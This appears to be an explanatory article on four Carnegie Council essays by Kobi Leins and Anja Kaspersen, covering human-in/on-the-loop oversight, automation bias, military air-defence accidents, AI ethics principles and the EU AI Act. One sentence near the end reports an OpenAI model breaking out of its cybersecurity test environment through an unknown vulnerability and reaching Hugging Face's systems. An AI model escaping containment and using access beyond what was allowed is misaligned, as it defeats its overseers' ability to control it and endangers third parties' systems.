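# Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen's Carnegie Council essays on AI ethics and governance

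## The authors, the Carnegie Council initiative and the four essays

Between November 2021 and June 2023, the Australian lawyer Kobi Leins and the former Norwegian diplomat Anja Kaspersen wrote four short essays on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The technology ethicist Wendell Wallach co-wrote the last with them. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonpartisan nonprofit in New York, published the essays. They cover the limits of human supervision over automated systems, the influence of hype and money on the debate about AI, and the effect of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) on how people think and how societies value people.

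### Two careers in disarmament and one initiative

Both authors worked in arms control before turning to AI. Leins managed programmes in humanitarian law, human rights law and disarmament for the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and then worked in two university faculties of engineering and computer science, according to *Dr Kobi Leins*, a profile by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Her book, *New War Technologies and International Law* (2022), is about weapons that use nanomaterials, which are substances engineered at a scale too small to see.

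Leins explained the thinking behind the book in *New War Technologies & International Law* (2022), a podcast that Kaspersen hosted for the Council. People at conferences kept telling her that no law covered the new technologies, and she wanted to show that existing treaties mostly do. Her model was the weapons review, the legal check that a state must make when it acquires or modifies a weapon. The reviewing lawyer has to start from a particular device and a particular use. Leins and Kaspersen ask for much the same with AI. Their first essay ends with the advice to find out, for each specific system, whether automation is "suitable, legally compliant, and ethical".

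Leins also once examined how governments comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. She said in the podcast that compliance takes import and export controls, policing and oversight of research, and that rules achieve little if nobody enforces them. That experience probably makes her skeptical of lists of AI principles. She also advises Standards Australia on international AI standards, which are one of the more practical alternatives to such lists.

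Kaspersen was a senior director at the World Economic Forum, then head of strategic engagement and new technologies at the Red Cross, then director of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, according to Carnegie Council's profile *Anja Kaspersen*. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years about autonomous weapons, and the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that argument. She is also a director at the IEEE, the largest professional body for engineers. Her background therefore covers both groups in the first essay, the engineers who built automated systems and the officials who wrote policy for them.

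Leins and Kaspersen came together at the Council through the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI), which ran from 2019 to 2024. The Council describes it in *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* as a "community of practice" that studied how AI affects equality, for better or worse, mainly through podcasts, events and articles. Wallach founded the initiative and directed it with Kaspersen, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. Leins sat on the board of advisors that helped them direct it. The board's more than forty former members include the AI researchers Gary Marcus, Daniela Rus and Francesca Rossi.

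### The essays, their dates and their authors

In order of publication, the four are:

- *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), 9 November 2021. Leins and Kaspersen argue that a person who merely supervises a complex automated system will seldom be able to control it, so the decision whether to automate at all deserves more attention.
- *Deus ex machina or Diabolus ex machina?*, 15 June 2022. Awe at a technology that people do not understand, together with corporate and philanthropic money, crowds out honest discussion of what AI cannot do.
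- *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), 18 August 2022. Those with the most to gain from AI have too much say over who takes part in the debate, and fear keeps insiders quiet about the technology's faults.
- *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), 5 June 2023, with Wallach. Generative AI can encourage people to obey without thinking and can lead societies to treat human beings as superfluous, two dangers that the authors describe with ideas from the philosopher Hannah Arendt.

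The Carnegie Council published related pieces by overlapping authors within weeks of each other, so it is easy to credit Leins and Kaspersen with work they did not write together. *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021) appeared one day after the first essay and raises several of the same concerns, but Kaspersen wrote it with Wallach, not Leins. Leins alone wrote *Mind Control to Major Tom* (2021), on a Chilean law about technology that can manipulate the brain. Cambridge University Press published it on its blog on 19 October 2021, and the Carnegie Council reprinted it ten days later. Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins wrote the 2023 essay together, and are all credited in the Council's newsletter and in the magazine Circus Bazaar, which reprinted the essay.

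The first two essays appeared seven months apart, so there could be another between them. However, the Carnegie Council lists only two written articles by Kaspersen between 18 February and 18 August 2022, both already mentioned above, and the rest of her listed work from those months is podcasts. The Council lists most titles from the preceding winter and the following year without their authors, so a fifth joint essay is possible, though there is no evidence of one.

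All four essays are opinion pieces. The first has fewer than a thousand words and the longest a little over two thousand. None reports an experiment, a survey or a systematic review. Leins and Kaspersen draw on other people's work, but they don't always name their sources. They name Arendt, the journalist Gillian Tett and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, but in the first essay they write that "research data" shows people cannot supervise machines for long without rising risk, and they cite no study. The closest they come to evidence of their own is a remark in the third essay that many insiders have voiced unease to them in private. The remark may well be true, but readers cannot check it.

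Some of the critics they cite also come from their own circle. In the third essay, Leins and Kaspersen quote the engineer Missy Cummings on the negative consequences of speaking out, describe the hostility that Marcus met, and report that Wallach felt deliberately excluded from key events. They disclose Wallach's post at AIEI but do not mention that Cummings and Marcus were connected to it. The Carnegie Council lists both as former members of the board on which Leins sat. This connection does not make the three critics' accounts less credible, but it does make them weaker evidence about the whole field than accounts from three unconnected people would be.

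### In, on and out of the loop

The first essay focuses on the loop terms, jargon for where a person stands in relation to a loop. In control engineering, a loop is a repeating cycle in which a system measures something, works out a response, acts, and measures again.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must act or give approval before the system's decision takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human *out of the loop*, the system runs without human input or supervision at the time.

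If a car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm, for example, the driver is in the loop. If it steers and brakes by itself while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel, the driver is on the loop. If it drives with nobody watching, people are out of the loop. Russ Altman, a bioengineering professor quoted by Stanford HAI, would rather have drivers who get a lot of help from their cars, and doctors with a useful AI assistant, than technology that can do the whole job alone.

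Drones are the military example. For years, one US Air Force pilot on the ground flew each Predator or Reaper. Colonel Brandon Baker, then in charge of the service's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this could not continue, and that one person should instead oversee a fleet of small aircraft that fly largely by themselves. He called this taking the man out of the loop and putting him on it, but added that a human would still make the decisions about airstrikes. The same person would therefore be on the loop for flying and in the loop for airstrikes, so anyone asking where "the human" stands in such a system first has to say which decision they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a text on AI and military ethics, warns that people often skip this step.

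Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three ways a person can be in the loop: trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process, and close interaction with the machine throughout. The second category includes both a clerk who clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour and a surgeon who studies one recommendation for a day.

*Meaningful human control* is meant to capture this difference. It is the demand, first made about weapons, that people keep real and informed control over what an autonomous system does. The loop terms describe only a person's position, so they cover the clerk, who is in the loop but has very little control. Meaningful human control requires that the person have enough knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome.

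Leins and Kaspersen use these terms loosely. The title of their essay names only the human on the loop, and they write of "meaningful human interaction on the loop", which combines two ideas. They open with a broader claim, doubting that any human "in, on, or nearby the loop" could oversee a complex system. That includes the arrangement where nothing happens until a person agrees. An argument about drivers who stop paying attention does not necessarily apply to that case.

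### Did policymakers take over an engineering term?

In the same opening paragraph, Leins and Kaspersen write that engineers originally required a human "in the loop" who could halt a system, and that policymakers then co-opted "on the loop" or "nearby the loop" to distance people further from the machines. They give no source for this history. The best available check is *Human Where?* (2022), in which Anderson and Fort searched old technical publications for the origins of each phrase.

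The engineering origin is right. Anderson and Fort think engineers were probably using "in the loop" in conversation by the 1940s. The first exact use of "human in the loop" they found in print is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. The context was missile fire control, in which a human operator was part of the aiming mechanism.

Those engineers found operators hard to describe with an equation because people adapt to whatever equipment they are given. The naval researchers Birmingham and Taylor wrote in 1954 that the operator's task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Birmingham also held that machinery should replace the human wherever that was feasible. Both recognised that a person might watch over a machine for safety, but they treated this as a separate job and used "human in the loop" to mean the operator as a component of the system. Leins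 and Kaspersen start the story with a person who has a hand on the stop button, but that person was at most a secondary figure in it.

The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000, in work on touch-feedback devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. That use had nothing to do with supervision. They trace the supervisory sense to a 2011 paper on planning drone missions.

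The US Air Force was using it that way two years earlier. In its plan for the future of drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009, quoted in Computerwoche), the Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

This is the strongest historical support for Leins and Kaspersen's claim, because an arm of government used the phrase in setting out policy to announce that people would have a more distant role. It is weaker support for the words "in order to". The Air Force announced the change openly, and it forecast in the same plan that aircraft would come to assess a situation and act within micro- or nanoseconds, faster than any pilot can. The greater distance looks like a consequence the planners expected from faster machines. They also promised that "humans will retain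 the ability to change the level of autonomy", a line that *The Autonomy Question*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes with approval.

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the vocabulary in nearly the opposite way, to describe kinds of oversight. Anderson and Fort report that the group defined a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and a human on the loop as someone who can intervene while it is being designed and monitor it afterwards. The group added a "human in command", who oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decides when to use it at all. Anderson and Fort object that the terms had no ethical purpose to begin with, and that the group left out the older idea of the human as a replaceable part without dealing with the problem it raises.

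Policymakers did borrow an engineering term, and in at least one important case they used it for a plan that moved people further from decisions. The motive is unproven in general and fits the European group badly. Some engineers already wanted to get people out of the machinery in the 1950s, before the policy documents were written. Whether a supervisor can control a fast and complex system does not depend on who coined the phrase.

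The European definitions come from the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, an example of the principles-based governance that the other essays criticise. *Principles-based governance* means guiding AI by published values such as fairness and transparency, without binding rules or enforcement. By the time Leins and Kaspersen began to write together, companies, governments and international bodies had produced many such documents. When the Carnegie Council held a panel on the limits of AI ethics in April 2021, its organisers credited the field with bringing principles on privacy, safety and equality into the mainstream, then asked whether it had overlooked a more uncomfortable question about its own limits. That November, Kaspersen and Wallach wrote more bluntly in *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* that the talk about ethics had so far been only talk.

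## Why a human "on the loop" may not be able to control an AI system

In their 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, Leins and Kaspersen give seven reasons why a person who supervises an automated system may not be able to control it. They call these reasons "myths" in the title, but they are objections to one myth, that a system is safe as long as a human is watching it.

These reasons support two claims that Leins and Kaspersen do not separate. The stronger claim is that no human could oversee a complex system. The weaker one is that it is not enough to have a supervisor who is present but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to change anything. Better training and clearer screens could help a lot if only the weaker claim is true, but they are mostly wasted effort if the stronger one is.

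### Understanding the system

Leins and Kaspersen take "the loop" to mean the whole system: the sensors, the data, the AI model, the actuators (the parts that carry out actions), and how they work together. They argue that no single person can understand all of it, let alone intervene usefully. They add that hardly anyone can review code while it runs, especially when the software is embedded in another system or the reviewer needs a security clearance.

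This description is hard to dispute. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied accidents involving four. They report that the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. No operator could read that much code during an attack.

But people can control things without knowing everything about them. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument, and that a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics. He calls control meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. The developers need a deeper understanding than the operator, but he thinks they can get it from extensive testing, much as Kepler knew how the planets move before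 Newton explained why. The comparison works best for systems with a narrow job in a stable setting, because planets repeat their orbits. Testing is less reliable for a battlefield, where situations keep coming up that no tester tried.

In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot system's software sometimes classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Bode and Watts recount that the Army knew this but kept promising a technical fix instead of explaining the weakness to its operators. The crews could have used that information without knowing the code or understanding the whole system.

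### Attention and time

The next objection is that supervisors get bored and start to assume the machine cannot fail. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second.

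Boredom is only part of the problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines caught failures very efficiently, even though that job sounds more boring. People seem to miss failures when they are busy with other things and trust a machine that has behaved consistently.

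That trust can also override what people see for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students in a flight simulation a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that automation bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

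So an inattentive supervisor is a danger, but the jump from 33 to 82 percent is also large. How well people supervise depends heavily on how the machine behaves and what else they have to do.

Speed is a harder limit. Leins and Kaspersen write that today's systems decide in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to challenge them. Air defence allows more time, but Bode and Watts report that five short-range systems take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and it is hard to see how anyone could question a decision properly in that time. Adding a human check can also make the weapon useless for its purpose. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military required crews to get authorisation from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for years, said this "took Patriot out of the fight",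 because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

More time does not guarantee a good decision either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Aegis had also automatically changed the plane's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft, which probably added to the confusion. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the plane wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. The Vincennes crew's error is evidence against relying on humans as the safeguard, but the Sides captain's correct judgment under the same time pressure is evidence against the strong claim.

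Finally, Leins and Kaspersen argue that remote supervision makes these problems worse, because networks add delay and a distant supervisor misses whatever the sensors do not capture. The crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, killing 176 people, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and tried but failed to reach their superiors for authorisation. People on the spot can lack information too. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 seems to have operated without its usual command vehicle and radar support, so its crew probably couldn't tell what they were shooting at.

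Bode and Watts chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often supervision works. The two also favour a treaty on autonomous weapons and produced the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. But their accounts draw heavily on official investigations, and Hawley, who is not a campaigner, reached much the same conclusion about the Patriot.

### The people who supervise

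Leins and Kaspersen write that "the human" in these phrases usually belongs to a small group with access to the technology and a particular set of values. Such people may not represent the people the system affects, and their employers may not listen to them when money is at stake. A more representative supervisor might make a system fairer, but would still have only six seconds. Control depends more directly on whether the supervisor has the authority to stop the system.

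The last objection is that automation erodes the skills people need to question it. Between the two Gulf wars, the US Army became so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it used less experienced crews and trained them less. The officer who decided to fire on a British Tornado was 22 and fresh out of training. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the second war were against friendly aircraft, killing three people. Bode and Watts argue that automatic operation had made the crews' job more demanding while the Army was giving them less preparation for it.

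The Army chose to cut training, so this was not an inevitable effect of automation. But skills may also fade without such a choice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

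### What Petrov could do in 1983

The essay's example of a human who did control a system is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported it as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

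Petrov had less time to decide than the 30 minutes Leins and Kaspersen give him. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and the Soviet leadership needed part of that time to decide on a response. Petrov made up his mind within about five minutes, according to David Hoffman's 1999 account in The Washington Post, *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*. The essay also overstates his authority when it says that he had "the power to override the system". He could decide what to tell his superiors, which mattered enormously, but he could neither launch missiles nor forbid a launch.

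Several of the seven obstacles were present that night. Petrov did not understand every part of the system and could not inspect its code. His sensors were in orbit and gave him little information. As a Soviet officer, he was not representative of humanity. But he gave the alarm his full attention, had minutes rather than seconds, and had the expertise to see that the attack made no sense. He also had a second source to check and enough authority for his judgment to count.

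This is one case, and it is famous because it ended well, but it contradicts the strong claim. Together with the case of the captain of the Sides, it suggests that people can judge a machine's output without understanding the whole machine, if they have time and something to check it against. The weaker claim has much better support. The strong claim is nearly true only for systems that act within seconds, and only while they are running.

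### Can people exercise control in advance?

That leaves open whether people can control such a system before it starts. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) thinks keeping a person in each decision is sometimes a mistake. If a ship's defences stop more missiles without human approval, requiring that approval for the sake of safety is hard to justify. She also sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and describing, on equally good evidence, which targets a machine may attack in a given area.

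The philosopher Davidovic gives another reason to doubt human approval, which Leins and Kaspersen missed. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If operators keep rejecting correct recommendations because something on the screen misleads them, the developers change the screen until the operators accept those recommendations. This makes the system more accurate, but it also tunes the system to produce agreement. Operators' approval is then little evidence that they would catch a mistake.

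Wood (2026) goes further and argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can stop it after launch, as long as competent people understand its limits and set the rules it follows. For example, if an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when no farmers are working. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision that a person has already made. AI that recommends targets can be "will-offloading", even if a human approves every strike, because that person may simply defer to it. On Wood's view, the person approving strikes can therefore have less control than someone who launches a weapon they cannot stop.

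Wood's argument works well for responsibility, since someone who releases a weapon knowing its faults cannot blame the weapon. But he defines control so broadly that a soldier who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. Control in this sense does not help if a bulldozer unexpectedly turns up at night. Leins and Kaspersen want someone to be able to "pause, reflect, question, and stop", and setting rules beforehand does not give anyone that ability. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and can foresee roughly what the weapon will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

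DiNapoli would drop talk of loops, since a person can be in the loop without paying attention, but keep meaningful human control as the standard for choosing and attacking targets. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control at one stage requires more at another. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares require that a person be able to intervene. His own definition omits this requirement, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that do not meet it.

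The appeal to existing practice is the weakest part of his case. Bode and Watts argue that the same practice lowered the standard over decades, without open debate on whether it should. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, where it fails and the situation around them, and that they can scrutinise the machine's decisions. A vaguer rule may achieve little. Since 1987, US law has allowed missile defences to use lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision", but has never defined the phrase. Hawley says a "warm body" at the control station is enough to satisfy it.

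Most governments accept some version of the principle that humans need sufficient control over the use of force. Bode, writing for HCSS (2025), says this need now appears across various international initiatives. States have not agreed on what counts as sufficient.

### Deciding whether to automate at all

Leins and Kaspersen would first ask whether automation is the right choice for the problem. If it is, they want experts from varied fields involved throughout the system's development and use. They say this will have "far greater impact" than any human on the loop.

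A 2017 collision shows why earlier decisions matter. The American destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew. Federal investigators then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, as DiNapoli recounts. In the mode the crew were using, another station could take over the steering unilaterally, and in the confusion the crew did not know which station had control. Telling them to pay more attention at that point would have done little good.

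Researchers on military AI have since taken a similar approach. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues examine threats to human agency across a system's lifecycle, from design to retirement. At a UN meeting, Bode (2026) defined agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that a check at each stage may not be enough, because problems such as bias and unclear accountability span all of them.

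GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched, sets out the fullest version of this approach in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commissioners want developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start, and armed forces to test systems rigorously and train the people who use them. This is close to what Leins and Kaspersen proposed, but it is not fully independent support because Wallach and Bode were on the commission's expert advisory group and Cummings was a commissioner.

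Leins and Kaspersen ask whether to use AI in the first place, while the commissioners mostly discuss how to integrate it responsibly, apart from asking states to spell out which uses are unlawful. The commissioners also want "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions" to stay with human operators. The Patriot crews had that responsibility without the training or information to exercise it, so the rule can work only if operators get both.

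Leins and Kaspersen give no evidence that varied experts would do better than a supervisor, and they do not say who decides when the experts disagree. A design team also cannot step in to stop a system that goes wrong during use. Bode and Watts consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use decisive, and doubt that earlier control can replace it. The two approaches work better together, because good design and a willingness not to automate can ensure that people supervise only systems they can supervise.

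### One European law and two statements from Shenzhen

The essay's most practical advice is to challenge any promise of human control by asking what it means for a specific system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring or credit scoring, does fairly well on this test. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations using them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements address several of Leins and Kaspersen's objections.

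However, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent this bias. For some facial recognition and other biometric systems, two people must separately confirm a match, but the same review found the bias in teams as well. The article lets an overseer decide not to use a system in a particular situation. Other parts of the Act deal with whether a system should be built at all, and they ban some uses outright. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

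The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 do much worse. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI Arms Race Has a New Front* (2026) reports that, in its account of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

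Neither side named a system, a decision or anything that the human must be able to do. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also "involved" in military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi were more specific in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GC REAIM wants states to make that commitment legally binding. The commitment covers only one decision, but people might have minutes rather than seconds to make it.

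## Why AI ethics principles have had little effect

Human control is only one of many principles for AI. In 2022, Leins and Kaspersen wrote two essays that try to explain why these principles had changed so little. Put together, their explanation is a chain of four steps:

- People who do not understand AI are in awe of it, so they overlook its limits and risks.
- Companies and wealthy philanthropists pay for much of the research and many of the events, which lets them define which risks count.
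- Critics who depend on that money, or on jobs at those companies, keep quiet.
- Policies therefore multiply, but often lack "substantive analysis and implementation strategies".

The last step is the least developed. Lawmakers can also move slowly, give in to lobbying or fail to agree, even when critics speak freely.

### Awe and money

The June 2022 Carnegie Council essay *Deus ex machina or Diabolus ex machina?* takes the term *magical thinking* from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who warned that only people who misunderstood technology were in awe of it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He expected the magic to fade once someone explained how such a program worked, but his own secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for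 months, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

Leins and Kaspersen's example of magical thinking is a European Parliament document that called AI "the fifth element after air, earth, water, and fire". They blame such awe for much of the investment in AI. But some of the exaggeration starts among researchers and doesn't require a commercial motive. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes how some of them credit systems with understanding or even sentience, sometimes because of flawed tests or badly built data sets.

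Leins and Kaspersen suspect that companies invest partly to keep their share prices up. They also worry about philanthropy, drawing on the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings's work on "relational inequality", which is inequality in how people stand towards each other rather than in how much they have. A donor who pays for a village school may leave every family better off and still end up deciding what the children learn. Similarly, a foundation that funds research on one danger of AI can make it the field's priority, while people whom AI harms in other ways have no say.

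*Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?*, a Carnegie Council essay from August 2022, takes its question from David Post's book about the Internet, *In Search of Jefferson's Moose*. Post argued that whoever chooses the decision-makers has the greatest power. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff asks the same question about companies that profit from data on people's behaviour. She answers that these companies have the knowledge, the market decides, and the companies decide who decides. For example, if a government appoints an independent panel on AI, but most qualified candidates got their research money from a few technology companies, those companies have influenced the panel without choosing its members. Leins and Kaspersen cite an essay by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that this has already happened to universities and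 advisory panels.

The mechanism is plausible, but neither essay gives figures for this funding, and the passages on philanthropy name no donor or grant. Philanthropy can also fund criticism of rich donors, since the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded and endowed the Carnegie Council, which published the essays, in 1914.

### Social silence

Leins and Kaspersen see in AI the same *social silence* that Gillian Tett of the Financial Times described in finance before the crash of 2007-2008. Tett drew the term from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, and it refers to what a group leaves undiscussed in ways that protect existing power. She was one of the few journalists to warn about the financial products behind the crash. Insiders did not discuss the risks openly, though some uneasy bankers wrote to her team anonymously, and outsiders could not collect enough information to see the whole.

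Leins and Kaspersen are unsure who causes the silence. They report the suggestion that powerful people are "carefully engineering" it, but at the end they allow that silences may be unintentional. The remedy depends on the cause, because legal protection helps people who are afraid to speak but does little about subjects that nobody thinks to raise.

Their main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, including their environmental impact and hidden biases. In Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, which Leins hosted, Bender recalled that the paper began when Gebru asked what could go wrong, and that it mostly brought together existing research.

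Leins and Kaspersen write that Google fired Gebru for her part in the paper and for raising concerns about biased and hateful training data. Google disputes this. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, such as research on making large models more efficient, and that the team had submitted it too late for proper review. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had never resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she criticised the company to colleagues.

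Leins and Kaspersen give only Gebru's side, but she and Google agree that the company wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names taken off. The case therefore shows that a company can try to control criticism by its own researchers. It is weaker evidence that a company can silence that criticism, because the paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best known in the field.

They also compare AI to plastics, which people revered in the 1950s but which have since left microplastics in the oceans and the food chain. The comparison shows that a useful product can spread everywhere before anyone measures its harm, and that stopping production does not undo the harm. It does not show that AI's harms are as large or as lasting. A company can withdraw a faulty model from all its users in a day, although it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or restore jobs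 lost because of the model. The comparison also does not show that damage must become permanent before governments act. In the podcast, Bender gives the example of the ozone hole, which became less of a political issue after countries agreed on regulations.

### From principles to law

In *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?*, their Carnegie Council article of November 2021, Kaspersen and Wallach gave three reasons why AI ethics was failing. Discussions are too narrow, because they often start at development and miss the problems that arise when someone first conceives a system. Talk does not lead to action. And the debate stays in the "ivory tower", while most people learn about AI from films. They also warned of "ethics washing", using a show of ethical concern to justify pressing ahead. Two months later, they wrote in *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, a version for the World Economic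 Forum, that a surge of principles had appeared "without any significant change".

Kaspersen and Wallach mention commercial interests and the concentration of decisions in a few hands, but they mostly describe what is missing from the debate. In their essays, Leins and Kaspersen also explain how money and fear keep it out.

Defenders of principles can reply that principles come before law, because people have to agree roughly on what they want before they can write rules about it. The best evidence for this is the European Union, whose expert group published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The AI Act of 2024 cites the guidelines in its preamble and turns three of their headings (human oversight, transparency and data governance) into legal requirements for high-risk systems. Neither of the 2022 essays mentions the Act, although the European Commission had proposed it more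 than a year earlier, in April 2021.

The same document can serve as both ethics washing and preparation for law. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in Der Tagesspiegel in 2019 that the group had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow, under industry pressure. One was the scoring of citizens by the state, and the Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Another was autonomous weapons, which the Act does not address because it excludes military AI.

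Since August 2025 the Act has also put duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because European standards bodies had not finished turning the legal requirements into technical specifications, which it had asked them to do by April 2025. International standards exist but can be undemanding. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, requires an organisation to have a process for managing AI risks, and auditors can certify that it does, but the standard does not set a level of acceptable risk.

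The United States is further behind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Some states have already acted. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, which several companies had previously done voluntarily.

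Leins and Kaspersen were largely right about 2022, when these principles had produced little binding law, but they underestimated what the principles could lead to. Still, the Act came five years after the European guidelines and needed a legislature to pass it, and companies were free to ignore the guidelines in the meantime.

### The snake-oil charge in 2026

In June 2022, Leins and Kaspersen dismissed many "AI solutions" as "corporate snake oil and pixie dust". They thought these products merely applied more data and computing power to problems that well-trained people could often solve better and more cheaply.

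This would be badly wrong in 2026 as a description of AI in general. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* how an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test that year, used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Much of the progress since 2022 has come from the larger data sets and greater computing power that Leins and Kaspersen played down.

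However, they were writing about products "far from the cutting edge of AI research", and some of those deserved the label. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in a real hospital it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

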